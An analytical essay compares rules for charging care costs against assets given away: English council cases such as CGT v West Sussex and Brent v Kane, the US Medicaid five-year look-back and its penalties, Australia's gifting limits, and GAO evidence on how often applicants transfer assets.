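The High Court considered the second rule in *CGT v West Sussex* in February 2026. Kelly's *Personal injury payments, reverse indemnities and charging for care costs* describes the background. CGT, born in 1994, suffered a brain injury as an infant that left him with severe cognitive impairment and epilepsy. In 2012 the Criminal Injuries Compensation Authority, the public body that compensates victims of violent crime, awarded him more than £3.5 million, including £2.6 million for future care. The money went into a trust.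 His mother, who managed his affairs, promised not to seek public funding for his care unless the Court of Protection agreed that this was in his best interests, for example because the award no longer covered his needs.

She died in 2013, and his father took over without making any such promise. The father asked West Sussex County Council to help, and from 2020 it paid towards the care without accepting that it had to. In June 2024 it stopped and asked for £271,253.44 back. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court quashes refusal by council to fund care needs* reports that the judge overturned the council's decision.

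The council argued that the rule for injury trusts should not cover money meant for care, citing the next paragraph of the regulations, which covers injury payments outside a trust and excludes any part that a court has set aside for care. Judge Auerbach thought this showed the opposite, since the drafters knew how to exclude care money and had not done so for trusts. The council also argued that CGT would be paid twice for the same care. The judge replied that the rule against double recovery exists to protect whoever has to pay damages, and that a council assessing someone's means should simply apply the regulations. According to Solicitors Journal's *CGT v West Sussex*, he ordered the council to pay the trust £66,979.15.

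The judge's conclusion is hard to fault on the wording but less comfortable as policy, because one public body had already given CGT £2.6 million for care that another then had to fund. The judge refused to treat the two as a single public purse, since each has its own budget and rules. He thought double payment was a matter for whoever sets the award. The Compensation Authority had tried to deal with it when setting the award, through the mother's promise, but the promise did not bind the father. An award could leave out the cost of care, but the injured person would then depend on the council for life, even for care it judged unnecessary.

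### Billing the person who received the money

A council can seek payment from the recipient of an asset as well as from the giver. Section 70 of the Care Act 2014, headed *Transfer of assets to avoid charges*, makes the recipient liable if the council has met the giver's care needs and the giver transferred the asset for nothing, or for less than its value, with the intention of avoiding charges. The recipient owes the difference between what the council would have charged without the transfer and what it did charge.

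For the man with the £50,000, that difference comes to £27,551 after a year in the care home, made up of 36 weeks at £750 and 16 weeks at £33 to £35. If he gave £30,000 to his daughter and £20,000 to his son, the council must split the bill in proportion to what each gained, so the daughter owes about £16,530 and the son about £11,020. They keep the remaining £22,450, which they could have inherited if their father had kept the money, paid his own fees and died after a year.

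No recipient can owe more than they gained. A son who paid £160,000 for a house worth £200,000 can owe at most £40,000, minus an allowance for the costs of a sale, however long his mother's care lasts. The gain is based on the market value at the time of the transfer. Recipients can be liable even if they did not know why the giver made the gift, and the section contains no defence for someone who has already spent the money, though the government can make exceptions by regulation. The grandson who put his grandmother's gift towards a house could therefore face a bill, but only if she had meant to avoid charges.

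Section 70 fits awkwardly with notional capital. Procedures Online's *Deprivation of Assets and Enforcement of Debts*, a manual for council staff, advises councils to charge the giver first, as if they still had the asset, and to turn to the recipient if the giver cannot pay. North Tyneside Council's *Financial assessment considerations* sets out the same first step. But if a council has charged the giver the full amount, section 70, read literally, leaves no difference to claim from the recipient, even if the giver paid nothing. The previous law avoided this by measuring the shortfall against the money the council had received. A court would probably try to avoid such a self-defeating result, and the Department of Health and Social Care's notes to the Act say the section is for recovering "lost income". A careful council might still prefer to reassess the giver without the notional capital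 before billing the recipient.

Wales has a nearly identical rule in section 72 of the Social Services and Well-being (Wales) Act 2014, except that the person who transfers the asset "may be P but need not be so", where P is the person who needs care. The recipient's debt depends on what the council would have charged the person who made the transfer, so the difference matters only where the council can charge someone other than P. The most likely example is a parent who gives away savings to avoid paying for a disabled child's support. The Welsh rule is the more useful model for designed minds, because a designer who moved its money out of reach would not be the one in need.

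### The Kane family's house

Thompson (2015) explains in *Home advantage*, an article for tax advisers, that before the Care Act councils could bill the recipient of an asset only if the resident had transferred it in the six months before moving permanently into a care home, or while living there. Councils could still count earlier gifts against the resident, but they could not use this power to make the family pay. Many people took this to mean that any gift was safe after six months.

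The High Court case *Brent v Kane* (2014) arose under those rules. Owen Kane, who had dementia, lived in residential care from October 2007 until he died in November 2013. The London Borough of Brent paid for his care and said that his estate and his sons, Michael and Robert, owed it £162,650.30. Over a few days in early April 2007, the sons registered a power of attorney over their father's affairs, took out mortgages in their own favour on the family house, and became co-owners with him, each receiving a quarter. They said their shares made up the half that their mother had left them, though the council questioned whether her will was genuine.

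The house sold in 2008 for £340,000. Before Owen Kane received his share, each son took £64,880.95 to pay off his mortgage, leaving their father with £37,861.21. The sons first said they had lent him money, and later said he was repaying them for building work, carers' fees and school fees.

The transfer took place about six months before Owen Kane entered care, so a few days might have decided whether the old power covered it. The council also had an argument that did not depend on the date. Under section 423 of the Insolvency Act 1986, a court can reverse a gift or cheap sale if someone made it to put assets out of reach of a person who has, or may later have, a claim against them. Councils can still use this section where the Care Act does not help them.

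The judgment of November 2014 dealt with whether Brent could have the files of the solicitors who had handled the transactions. Advice from a lawyer is normally confidential, but not if the client wanted it for a fraud or something similarly underhand. The deputy judge, Monty, noted that the sons knew from their mother's time in care that charges depended on a person's means, that their father could no longer manage his affairs, and that no proper evidence supported the loans. He found enough to suggest sharp practice and ordered the family to hand over the files, but said he had not decided whether there had been any. The trial was due in April 2015, and its outcome was still awaited when Thompson wrote that May.

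Solicitors Journal's *Fraud unravels all* warned that advice on protecting assets from care fees is unlikely to be confidential. That goes further than the judgment, which depended on unusual transactions and changing explanations. A client who asks a solicitor what would happen if she gave her house away is in a different position from one who asks for help hiding it. Even so, the decision gives councils a way to get direct evidence of motive, which they usually lack.

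### When the money cannot come back

After a finding of deprivation, the claimant can ask for the money back, but the recipient may refuse to return it, or may have spent it or lost it in a divorce. The claimant is then poor but legally treated as still having the money, and what happens next depends on which kind of support they need.

The Procedures Online manual tells social care staff that a finding of deprivation should not affect the care a person receives. The law supports this more strongly for care at home than for care homes. Kelly points out that a council must arrange care outside a care home even for someone who can afford to pay, if that person asks. For a care home, the statutory guidance says only that the council "may choose" to do so. Regulation 12 also forbids the council to contribute to a permanent resident's fees while their capital, real or notional, exceeds £23,250.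 The council can still arrange the place, pay the home and bill the resident for the full amount, but it has no general duty to do so.

Staffordshire County Council's *ASC policy* shows how much that choice could matter. Among people paying their own way, the council finds care homes only for those who can pay by direct debit and whose capital is likely to fall below the limit within three months. That makes sense for someone with real savings, but it would leave a man with £50,000 of notional capital and no money without help until he found a home willing to take him unpaid. His notional capital would not fall while he waited, because regulation 23 reduces it only for weeks in which the council has charged him more. A council that did this would risk a legal challenge, and it has a separate duty to arrange care for people who lack the capacity to do so and have nobody to act for them.

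Where the council does provide the care, the man goes into debt because he is charged as if he still had the money, even after the notional capital has dropped below the limit. Suppose his only income is the full new State Pension of £241.30 a week. The council adds £35 of assumed income, making £276.30, and must leave him £31.80 for personal expenses, so it charges £244.50. That is £3.20 more than his whole pension. Someone who still had the savings would pay the £35 out of them, but this man would have nothing left for personal expenses and would fall further into debt every week.

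Under the guidance, councils must keep repayments affordable, can write a debt off, and have to try other methods before going to court. They also have only six years from the date each sum falls due to start proceedings. So the council often bears the cost, unless it can recover the money from the recipient under section 70.

Universal Credit claimants have less protection. Regulation 50 has no exception for someone who has tried and failed to get the money back, and no power to bill whoever received it. The woman who gave £25,000 to her brother gets nothing from the benefit for food or rent for nine months, and he owes the DWP nothing. The finding gives him a reason to return the money only if he cares what happens to her. She can try to persuade him, appeal against the finding, or try to show that the DWP has reduced the notional capital too slowly.

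## The Medicaid five-year look-back and other fixed windows

If an applicant has given money away, an American Medicaid agency refuses to pay for her long-term care for a number of months that depends on the size of the gift, rather than counting the money as savings she still has. Congress set this rule in 42 U.S.C. 1396p(c), and states must include it in their Medicaid programmes. The text, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Liens, Adjustments and Recoveries, and Transfers of Assets*, leaves far less to officials' judgement than regulation 50 does.

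### From the gift to the penalty

The penalty affects only long-term care. It applies to nursing homes, the same level of care in other institutions, and the home care that states offer under federal waivers as a substitute for a nursing home. Each state chooses whether to apply a penalty to people who receive other kinds of care at home. Medicaid can keep paying for the person's doctors and hospital treatment.

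The look-back period covers the 60 months before the first date on which the applicant both lives in an institution and has applied for Medicaid. A second application doesn't move the date. Under North Carolina's manual for caseworkers, revised on 30 June 2026, the look-back date stays the same whatever the person does later.

Officials then look for anything that the applicant or the applicant's spouse transferred for less than its market value. They count the shortfall, so a woman who sells a $200,000 house to her son for $160,000 has given away $40,000. If a daughter takes money out of an account she shares with her mother, officials treat the mother as having transferred her share of the money. Turning down an inheritance can count too, because the law includes assets that people would have received but for their own actions. Officials ignore most homes that applicants keep, but they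 usually impose a penalty for giving one away.

Congress also dealt with gifts that people disguised as loans or purchases. CMS's guidance to the states, *New Medicaid Transfer of Asset Rules Under the Deficit Reduction Act* (2006), describes loans to relatives that nobody expected to be repaid, with years of token instalments and a clause cancelling the debt when the lender died. Other applicants paid a relative for the right to live in the relative's house for life but never moved in. A loan now counts as a gift unless the borrower must repay it in equal instalments within the lender's life expectancy and would still owe the balance if the lender died. Buying the right to live in someone else's home also counts as a gift unless the buyer lives there for at least a year.

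Applicants can get under the asset limit by spending their money, and agencies don't ask whether the spending was reasonable. Medicaid Long Term Care's *Medicaid’s Look-Back Period* lists paying off debts, taking a vacation and adapting the home among the ways to do this without a penalty. The man in Knaresborough who spent part of his inheritance on drink and foreign holidays would have had to show an American agency little more than where the money went.

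Finally, the state divides the total by the penalty divisor, which is the average monthly price of private nursing care, either statewide or local, at the time of the application. The state may not round the result down.

Because the divisor is an average, the giver's fees during the penalty rarely equal the amount she gave away. If the divisor is $10,000, a gift of $120,000 means twelve months without Medicaid funding. Over that year she would owe $144,000 in a home that charges $12,000 a month, or $96,000 in one that charges $8,000.

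### Three gifts

The table keeps the divisor at $10,000 and assumes that each giver is already in a nursing home and has no money left.

| Gift | When she made it | Months without funding if she applies today | Months until the gift falls outside the look-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | 24 months ago | 12 | 36 |
| $120,000 | 61 months ago | none | already outside |
| $900,000 | 59 months ago | 90 | just over 1 |

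The woman who gave $120,000 two years ago should apply at once, because the penalty is much shorter than the wait for the five-year window to end. The woman who gave $900,000 should wait two more months, while her children pay the home about $20,000, and then apply with no penalty. If she applies today, she loses seven and a half years of funding. Withdrawing the application and trying again would not remove the penalty, although she would escape it if her children gave everything back.

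More generally, someone who gave away G dollars m months ago faces a penalty of G ÷ 10,000 months if she applies now, or a wait of 60 − m months if she doesn't. Waiting is better whenever the penalty would be longer than the wait, so nobody who understands the rule goes without funding for more than 60 months. The penalty has no upper limit, as Texas Health and Human Services' *Chapter I, Transfer of Assets* confirms, but only people who apply too early receive a very long one.

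Congress was less severe with SSI, the cash benefit. In 1999 it restored a penalty for giving assets away, with a 36-month look-back, and the penalty can last no longer than 36 months however large the gift.

### How half the savings used to survive

The look-back used to be shorter. The New Hampshire Department of Health and Human Services' *Look-back Period for Transfers of Assets* (2013) gives only 30 months for gifts made up to 10 August 1993. The more important change in 2006, though, was to the penalty's start date.

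Under the old law, the penalty period started in the month of the gift or the month after. ThinkAdvisor's *Congress Tightens Rules for Medicaid Planning* (2006) describes the "half-a-loaf" strategy that this allowed. Suppose a widow with no income has $122,000 and enters a nursing home that charges $10,000 a month, and the state also divides gifts by $10,000 to set the penalty in months. If she pays her own way, the $120,000 above the limit lasts a year, and Medicaid pays from the thirteenth month. Under the old law, she could give her daughter $60,000 on the day she moved in, which started a six-month penalty, and pay the home for those six months with the other $60,000. By the seventh month her money had run out and the penalty was over, so Medicaid paid and her daughter kept the $60,000.

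A giver with some income could give away more than half of her savings above the limit. If the widow had a pension of $2,000 a month, she would need only $8,000 a month from her savings. She would choose a gift G so that the penalty, G ÷ 10,000 months, lasted as long as the rest of her money, (120,000 − G) ÷ 8,000 months. The gift would be $66,667, with a penalty of six months and twenty days. In general, with savings S above the limit, divisor d, monthly fees c and monthly income i, she could give away S × d ÷ (d + c − i).

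People who planned earlier could keep everything. The penalty on a $120,000 gift ran out after a year, so someone who made the gift two years before applying faced no penalty. Many states also ignored penalties of less than a month. In an example from Reif, a woman gives her granddaughter $4,900 a month where care costs $5,000 a month. She can move $45,000 in less than ten months without a penalty, because the penalty for each gift rounds down to zero.

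For gifts made since 8 February 2006, the penalty starts on the later of the date of the gift and the date when the applicant is in care, has an approved application and would be getting Medicaid funding if there were no penalty. If the widow tries half a loaf now, she pays for six months with the $60,000 she kept. Her six-month penalty begins only when she is down to $2,000. The home still charges private fees for all twelve months, and only her daughter has the money for the last six.

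CMS's 2006 guidance on the new start date required applicants to be receiving care already before a penalty could begin. People applying for care at home often could not get it until Medicaid paid for it, and Medicaid would not pay until the penalty had run, so their penalty could never start. McKnight's Senior Living reports that CMS later revised the guidance to end "an infinite penalty period". The penalty for people applying for home care now starts no later than when they would otherwise have received that care.

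Congress left a gap that, as Reif shows, lets a giver with an income still save something. In her example, Rose has $92,000 and an income of $2,000 a month, and needs a nursing home that costs $5,000 a month. If Rose pays her own way, she draws $3,000 a month from her savings, and Medicaid takes over after 30 months. If she instead gives $90,000 to her granddaughter Lily, moves into the home and applies for Medicaid, the penalty is 18 months. During that time Rose pays the home her $2,000 each month and Lily pays the other $3,000, which costs Lily $54,000 and leaves her with $36,000. The plan works because the agency sets the penalty by dividing the gift by the full price of care, while Rose's income pays part of that price. It also depends on Lily, who has no legal duty to pay.

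Another method reverses the half-a-loaf strategy. A mother gives away all $120,000 and accepts a twelve-month penalty, then her daughter returns $60,000. In states that shorten the penalty in proportion to the amount returned, it falls to six months, and the returned money pays for the mother's care during that time. The federal text provides only for the return of *all* the assets, which gives states a good reason to refuse a partial reduction. Reif counts at least eleven states that have blocked the method.

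### Proving another purpose

Applicants who gave away or undersold assets during the look-back period can avoid the penalty by making what the law calls "a satisfactory showing" to the state. They can show that they meant to get a fair price, that they made the transfer exclusively for some purpose other than qualifying for Medicaid, or that they have got everything back.

Congress expected federal regulations to explain what counts as satisfactory. In its manual for the states, reproduced in ElderLawAnswers' *Exceptions to Application of Transfer of Assets Penalties*, CMS told each state to decide for itself until the regulations appeared. Stone reports an informal survey from autumn 2005, in which some states considered the applicant's health and living arrangements at the time of the gift, and others penalised every gift automatically. Automatic penalties are hard to reconcile with the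 law, because applicants cannot prove their purpose to officials who don't consider it.

Minnesota's test is strict. Under the state Department of Human Services' *Medical Assistance for Long-Term Care Services*, officials presume that a gift was an attempt to qualify unless the applicant has convincing evidence that it was exclusively for another reason. An archived page from the same department, *Transfers Made for Purposes Other Than to Qualify for Medical Assistance*, lists reasons that could never rebut the presumption, including preserving an estate for heirs, avoiding probate and reducing taxes. A man who gave his children money to save tax would have failed this test even if he never thought about Medicaid. That seems wrong, since saving tax is plainly a purpose other than qualifying.

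North Carolina's approach is closer to the British one. Its caseworkers consider the applicant's age and health when she made the gift, how much she kept for her future needs, and whether anyone in the family had asked about Medicaid's limits. They also consider whether she later had an accident or discovered an illness. Regularly giving each relative $1,000 at Christmas and on birthdays is evidence of a motive other than qualifying for Medicaid, and so is a one-off gift by someone who did not anticipate needing care. Under the manual, consulting a lawyer about her estate does not necessarily mean that an applicant was hiding money.

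So the grandmother who gave $15,000 four years before her stroke would have a reasonable case in North Carolina and a much weaker one in Minnesota. Massachusetts might have refused her as well. Reif cites a study of appeal decisions there, which found that fewer than a quarter of applicants who argued about the purpose of their gifts in 2007 succeeded. Single large gifts were especially hard to defend because nothing else in the giver's history helped explain them.

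### Gifts that bring no penalty

Some gifts are exempt whatever the motive. Owners can give their home to:

- a husband or wife;
- a child who is under 21, blind or disabled;
- a brother or sister who already owns part of it and lived there for at least a year before the owner went into care;
- a son or daughter who lived there for at least two years before then and provided care that kept the parent out of an institution.

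Applicants can also transfer any other asset to a spouse, to a blind or disabled child, or into a trust solely for the benefit of a disabled person under 65.

Giving money to a spouse gains little, because officials add a couple's assets together. The exemption for a son or daughter who provided care is more like payment for that work. If the care keeps a parent out of a nursing home for two years, at $10,000 a month, it saves $240,000 for whoever would have paid the fees.

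The trust exemption could apply in Reif's example, because Lily is disabled and will never be able to support herself, and the beneficiary of an exempt trust does not have to be the giver's own child. If Lily is under 65 and meets the legal definition of disability, Rose could put the $90,000 into a trust for her without a penalty, and Lily would not have to pay the nursing home.

### The hardship waiver

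States must also waive a penalty that would cause undue hardship. Since 2006, federal law has defined this as depriving someone of medical care, so that their health or life would be endangered, or of food, clothing, shelter or other necessities. States have to tell people about the waiver, decide within a reasonable time and allow an appeal. A nursing home can apply on a resident's behalf, with her consent, and the state may pay the home to hold her bed for up to 30 days while officials decide.

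The hardship waiver is difficult to reconcile with the new start date. The penalty now begins only when the applicant has almost no money and needs nursing home care. Without funding, nearly everyone in that position would go without medical care or shelter, which is how Congress defined hardship. States would impose few penalties if they applied that definition literally, so those that refuse most waiver requests are leaving people in hardship as Congress defined it.

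In practice, states seem to have refused hardship waivers. The Massachusetts study found that officials granted none of the 23 hardship claims it examined from 2004 to 2007, and Reif reports that lawyers in other states described waivers as almost unobtainable. The Massachusetts sample is small, and many of its claims must have concerned gifts under the old law. But the old law was gentler, so the refusals are a bad sign for claims under the current one.

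Stone mentions the opposite worry, that people would give their money away on purpose and then plead hardship. Some states guard against this by asking whether the applicant has tried to recover the money. The question is sensible, but a woman with dementia may find it hard to show that she has tried to get $45,000 back from her nephew.

### California, New York and Congress

The Medicaid look-back period is generally sixty months, according to Medicaid Planning Assistance's *Understand Medicaid's Look-Back Period*, but two of the largest states have departed from that rule.

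California never put the 2006 changes into effect and looks back only 30 months for nursing home care. The state had no asset test in 2024 and 2025, so giving money away could not help anyone qualify. Now that the test is back, officials must therefore ignore gifts made in those two years.

New York applies the full 60-month look-back to nursing home care but has long had none for most Medicaid home care, so a New Yorker could give away her savings one month and qualify for a home carer the next. In 2020 the state legislated for a 30-month look-back on home care, but then postponed it several times. A penalty on home care might push frail people into nursing homes, which usually cost more, but without a look-back, people with plenty of money can get home care free.

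Congress has changed these rules little since 2006. A later overview by the Congressional Research Service still described the 2005 Act as the most recent federal limit on giving assets away. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 left the look-back at 60 months but tightened the limit on home equity. From January 2028, no state can let someone with more than $1 million of equity in an ordinary home qualify for long-term care, and the figure will not rise with inflation. From January 2027, Medicaid will pay an older person's bills from only the two months before an application, down from three, so applying late will cost slightly more.

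### Agnes and Florence

Reif compares Rose with other 72-year-old women with the same illness and income to show how the 2006 changes penalize people who have neither money nor coverage. Florence has saved $92,000. When she hears about the asset limit, she buys a Mercedes and a new kitchen, and she qualifies two months later. Delores has gambled her money away over the years and qualifies at once. Agnes also saved $92,000, but four years ago, while in good health, she gave $45,000 to a niece for medical school and $45,000 to a nephew who could not work after a car accident. Because care costs $5,000 a month, those gifts leave Agnes without funding for 18 months.

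Under the old law Agnes would have been safe, because both gifts were more than three years old and any penalty would have run out long before. Now she has to recover money that has been spent on tuition and a family's living costs. If she can't, and the state grants no waiver, she must leave the home or stay without paying. If she stays, the home bears the cost. Reif cites some lawyers who predicted that people would come to call the law the "Nursing Home Bankruptcy Act".

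Defenders of the law reply that somebody has to pay for care and that the old timing rule was useless. In a July 2006 press release, *CMS Takes Steps to Improve Coverage and Sustainability of Care*, CMS head Mark McClellan said that Medicaid could not afford to care for those who truly needed it if others used it "to protect inheritances". The Wyoming Department of Health's *Important Facts for State Policymakers* (2018) makes the same case for the tighter rules. According to Stone, supporters in Congress argued that the alternatives were to cut benefits, pay care providers less or exclude poorer people. The Congressional Budget Office expected the transfer provisions to save $2.4 billion from 2006 to 2010. Opponents answered that gifts were not a large part of Medicaid's financial problem, but whether that is true depends on how many people make them.

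McClellan also promised to work with the states so that people who had not deliberately shielded assets would escape the penalty. That is the right answer to Reif if the states keep to it, but the evidence from Massachusetts suggests that many officials would have refused Agnes.

The comparison with Florence is less damaging to the law than it looks. Florence spent her own money, and part of it is now in a house from which the state can try to recover its costs after she dies. A gift can leave the family with as much money as before. Agnes's relatives needed what she gave them, but the same rule also has to cover a son who puts a $90,000 gift in his savings account. It is still odd that Florence faces no penalty when she bought the car because of the asset limit, since a British council would ask why she bought it.

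Reif suggests waiving the penalty when the recipient has spent the money and nobody can recover it, unless the recipient bought something they could sell. But a nephew who spends the gift on rent could save his own wages instead, leaving him as well off as if he had saved the gift. Her proposal to drop the presumption against the applicant seems safer, because officials would have to weigh the evidence on both sides, and a gift made the week before an application would still look suspicious. She would also raise the $2,000 asset limit to $10,000 or $20,000, which would give people less reason to part with their savings.

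### Five years in Australia

Under Australia's means-tested Age Pension, a single person or a couple can give away up to A$10,000 in a financial year, and no more than A$30,000 over five years, without affecting the pension. Officials treat anything above those limits as still belonging to the giver for five years from the date of the gift, and assume that it earns interest. They don't have to show that the giver made the gift to get a bigger pension, and the amount they count does not shrink during the five years.

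Suppose a woman gives her son A$60,000. Officials ignore the first A$10,000 and count the other A$50,000 as if she still had it. If she is in the range where the pension falls as assets rise, she loses A$3 a fortnight for every A$1,000 counted, which is A$150 a fortnight, or A$19,500 over five years. She would have lost the same amount by keeping the A$50,000 in the bank, so giving it away doesn't change her pension during those five years. After that, her pension is A$150 a fortnight higher than if she had kept the money.

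Under this rule, the benefit lost because of a gift falls steadily as the gift gets older. If she had made the gift 59 months before claiming, officials would count it for one more month, and she would lose about A$325. A Medicaid applicant with a gift of the same age faces the full penalty, because the agency bases the penalty on the gift's size, whatever its age within the 60 months.

Australia's free allowance would also help American applicants, because Medicaid has no minimum amount for penalized gifts. CMS's guidance gives the example of someone who gave away $1,000 in each of the 60 months. A state can add these gifts up to $60,000 and impose a single penalty, which would be six months with a divisor of $10,000. Under the Australian limits, half of that sum would be exempt.

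Australia can be lenient more easily, because a pensioner who gives away too much loses part of an income, while a Medicaid applicant who does so loses a place in a nursing home. But a fixed window is easier to plan around when the date of need is known. Australians qualify by age at 67, so those who can afford to give money away can do it at 61, whereas few people know six years ahead that a stroke will put them in a nursing home.

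### What a fixed window gains and loses

A fixed window settles old gifts at once. The Sheffield widower put his house in a family trust more than seven years before he moved into a care home, and his family was still arguing about his blood pressure when the case reached the Ombudsman in 2016. If he had given the house away outright on the same date, a Medicaid agency would have had nothing to investigate. A fixed window also lets a family work out in advance whether a gift will count against it, which is impossible in England because no gift there is old enough to be certainly safe.

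A fixed window also makes recent gifts easier to deal with. Norfolk spent months considering whether Mr Y had a carer or a cleaner when he gave his children £68,000. An American caseworker would need only the bank statements to establish that he made the gift within the look-back period, and the family would then have to explain it.

This saves officials more work than it saves applicants. North Carolina asks for statements covering all 60 months and checks property and vehicle records. If statements are missing, its caseworkers accept a sample from each year or, if necessary, the applicant's word. Reif warns that other states are less forgiving. A woman who paid $20,000 for a car and lost the cheques could be treated as having given the money away and face a four-month penalty.

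The abrupt cutoff at sixty months is the worst feature of the Medicaid version, and Congress could remove it without asking about motives. The rule could count a smaller share of each gift as time passes, falling from all of it in the first month to none after the sixtieth. The $900,000 gift would then count as $15,000 at 59 months, for a penalty of a month and a half, and the giver would gain almost nothing by waiting longer. The drawback is that planners would face smaller penalties for gifts made within the five years. The $120,000 gift made two years before applying would bring a penalty of 7.2 months instead of twelve.

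No adjustment of this kind would help Agnes much. Her gifts were 48 months old, so they would count as $18,000. With care at $5,000 a month, she would still face more than three months with no money and no funding. To spare her completely, officials would have to ask why she gave the money away and believe her answer, when the only evidence for it is that she was well at the time.

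## How many people give assets away to qualify, and whether the rules stop them

The look-back rule mistakenly treats Agnes like someone hiding savings from the nursing home. How often it makes this error, and how much money it saves, depend on how many people give assets away to qualify. In 2005 GAO contacted nine states and found that none systematically tracked gifts or penalties. According to California Healthline's *Many States Do Not Track Asset Transfer Data for Medicaid Applicants*, GAO estimated from a national survey that about 22% of households with someone over 65 had given cash away, but the survey did not collect their reasons.

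### 540 files from before the change

GAO's *Medicaid Long-Term Care* (2007) reviewed the files of 540 randomly selected applicants for nursing home funding, 180 each from Maryland, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. The applications dated from the 2005 fiscal year or earlier, so the old look-back period and start date applied. The states eventually approved 465 of the applicants, and 47 of those (about 10%) had given away assets or sold them for less than they were worth during the look-back period.

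Most of the 47 had not given away much. The median total was $15,152, and 22 had given away $10,000 or less, while six had given away more than $80,000. The smallest gift was $1,000 from a mother to her child. The largest transfer was $201,516 in real estate fees, which was not really a gift, paid from a trust that should have been spent only on the applicant's care.

The penalties delayed funding for only two of the 47 people, one by a month and the other by six. Nine others had given away less than the price of a month's care, so the states rounded their penalties down to zero. The remaining 36 applied after their penalties had run out. GAO calculated that under the 2006 rules all 47 would have waited, with a median delay of about three months.

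Some of those 36 may have used the half-a-loaf strategy, while others may have helped a grandchild and fallen ill a year later. The files don't show which. Givers who were already in a home had been there a little over five months on average when they applied, compared with a little over four for applicants generally. Half-a-loaf planning would produce a gap like that, but so would having slightly more money to spend before applying, and the givers did have more.

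GAO also used the Health and Retirement Study, a University of Michigan survey that interviews older Americans every two years. Among nursing home residents on Medicaid, 9.2% reported giving cash to relatives around the time they moved in, compared with 23.2% of other residents. Four years before the move, the figures were 12.0% and 25.1%. A few of the residents not on Medicaid may have been waiting for the look-back period to pass, but most were probably better off. The median gift at entry was $2,194 in both groups. Giving money to relatives is therefore common among people who gain nothing from Medicaid by doing it, so a gift alone is weak evidence that someone planned to qualify.

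### Files from after the change

GAO's *Medicaid* (2014) did the same with 350 applications from Florida, New York and South Carolina, nearly all made under the full five-year look-back. The states had approved 294 of them.

| | 2007 review | 2014 review |
|---|---|---|
| States | Maryland, Pennsylvania, South Carolina | Florida, New York, South Carolina |
| Look-back period | 36 months | 60 months |
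| Approved applicants | 465 | 294 |
| Applicants with penalisable transfers | 47 (10%) | 15 (5%) |
| Median total transferred | $15,152 | $24,608 |
| Largest total | $201,516 | $296,221 |
| Median penalty | 2 months | nearly 4 months |

The two reviews covered different places, so the fall from 10% to 5% may not be an effect of the 2006 change. Of the 15 people in the second review who gave assets away, 14 lived in New York, which the first review did not cover.

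South Carolina was in both reviews. In the first, 21 of its 135 approved applicants, almost 16%, had given assets away. In the second, only one had, although caseworkers were now looking back five years instead of three. GAO had picked counties with relatively high incomes among the old, where one would expect more gifts. This drop is the best sign of deterrence in either review. Still, each review covered only two or three counties in the state, and in the first the share ranged from 11% in Greenville to 24% in Orangeburg, where only 17 people were counted and four had given assets away. GAO warned against generalising from the first sample to a whole state, or from the second to any other applicants.

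### Money that left without a penalty

Counting penalised gifts misses people who qualified by other methods. In 2014 GAO staff also interviewed nine elder-law attorneys and telephoned 17 law offices undercover to ask how a client might qualify. They then checked the files for the methods they had heard about.

Sixteen of the 294 approved applicants had bought a personal service contract, under which someone, often a son or daughter, agrees to do tasks such as shopping and driving to medical appointments. The median price was $37,000, well above the median penalised gift, and officials accepted all of the contracts as fair exchanges. One applicant paid their son $134,316 up front for 20 hours of work a week at $35 an hour, over an estimated 3.7 years. That payment is a wage if the son does the work, but if the parent dies in the first year, most of it is a gift that caseworkers will not count.

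Five applicants seem to have used a version of the half-a-loaf strategy that works under the new start date. One man gave his children $62,470, which brought a six-month penalty, and lent another $63,118 to one of them in return for a promissory note. The child repaid him $10,543 a month during the penalty, which he could put toward the nursing home until Medicaid began paying. About half of his money stayed with the family, as it would have before 2006.

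The largest sums belonged to married couples. A husband or wife living at home can refuse to contribute to the other's care, and the state must then decide whether to sue. Some states do not. Of the 70 married applicants GAO reviewed, 13 had a spouse who refused. Those spouses kept $5.7 million between them, not counting their homes, and two kept more than $1 million each. The total was at least $4.3 million more than they could have kept under the ordinary rules for couples, which allowed each spouse at most $117,240 in 2014, though some of the excess may have been exempt for other reasons. The 15 people penalised for giving assets away cannot have transferred more than about $2.3 million in total, and probably transferred far less.

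These figures support a critic of GAO's work, the Center for Long-Term Care Reform, an advocacy group that wants more people to plan privately for care. In *GAO Punts on Medicaid Planning*, the group complained that the 2005 report had studied the wrong questions with the wrong data. In *How Real is Medicaid Asset Spend Down?*, it argues that the asset test crushes the poor and gives richer people an "off ramp". GAO's own files show that such a way out exists, at least for couples in the two states where spouses refused to contribute, but that few people use it. In the same sample, 41% of applicants had $2,500 or less in total, including things Medicaid does not count.

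### Gifts that nobody reports

A caseworker can penalise a gift only if the applicant mentions it or the records reveal it. In the 2007 review, caseworkers had found about half of the recorded gifts themselves in South Carolina, compared with 9% in Maryland and 4% in Pennsylvania. Applicants in South Carolina may have been less frank, but it is more likely that officials there looked harder. Roughly 8% of approved applicants in South Carolina, 9% in Maryland and 5% in Pennsylvania had reported a gift themselves. These rates are much closer together than the official ones, which include the gifts caseworkers found. If officials in the other two states had uncovered hidden gifts as often as those in South Carolina, the overall figure would have been nearer 15% than 10%.

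That is within the range GAO reported in 1997, citing reviews in two states that found 13 to 22% of applicants had transferred assets. Those reviews also found that the transferred assets often would not have paid for a year in a nursing home, and sometimes not for a month.

Many states ask for too few records to find past transfers easily. GAO reported that 17 required every applicant to document financial assets for the full 60 months, while 27 asked for only the current month, which would not show a cheque written three years earlier. Congress had told states to phase in electronic checks with banks from 2009, but no state had a complete system when GAO surveyed them for a 2012 report.

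The files have another gap that better detection would not close, because they contain only people who applied. Someone who gave away a house and then paid for care until the look-back period ended appears as an applicant with no gifts. Someone who read about the penalty and kept the money does not appear at all, and neither does a woman like Agnes whose family decided that applying was hopeless and looked after her at home.

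### Asking people what they expect

Surveys of people who have not applied can fill part of that gap. Bassett (2004), in *Medicaid's Nursing Home Coverage and Asset Transfers*, used a 1993 survey of Americans aged 70 and over who were living in the community. Interviewers asked them to estimate, from 0 to 100, their chance of moving to a nursing home within five years. They also asked whether they had given $500 or more to a child, grandchild or anyone else in the past year. If Medicaid encourages gifts, people who expect to need a nursing home should give more often than similar people who don't.

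Among 3,393 households, those whose main respondent put the chance of entering a nursing home at 60% or more were over five percentage points more likely to have made a gift than those whose main respondent put it low. The difference was 13 points when a husband or wife gave such a high figure. Bassett adjusted for income, education, number of children, health and how long people expected to live. The health adjustment matters because people in poor health gave less often, presumably to keep money for medical bills, which would otherwise have hidden part of the effect.

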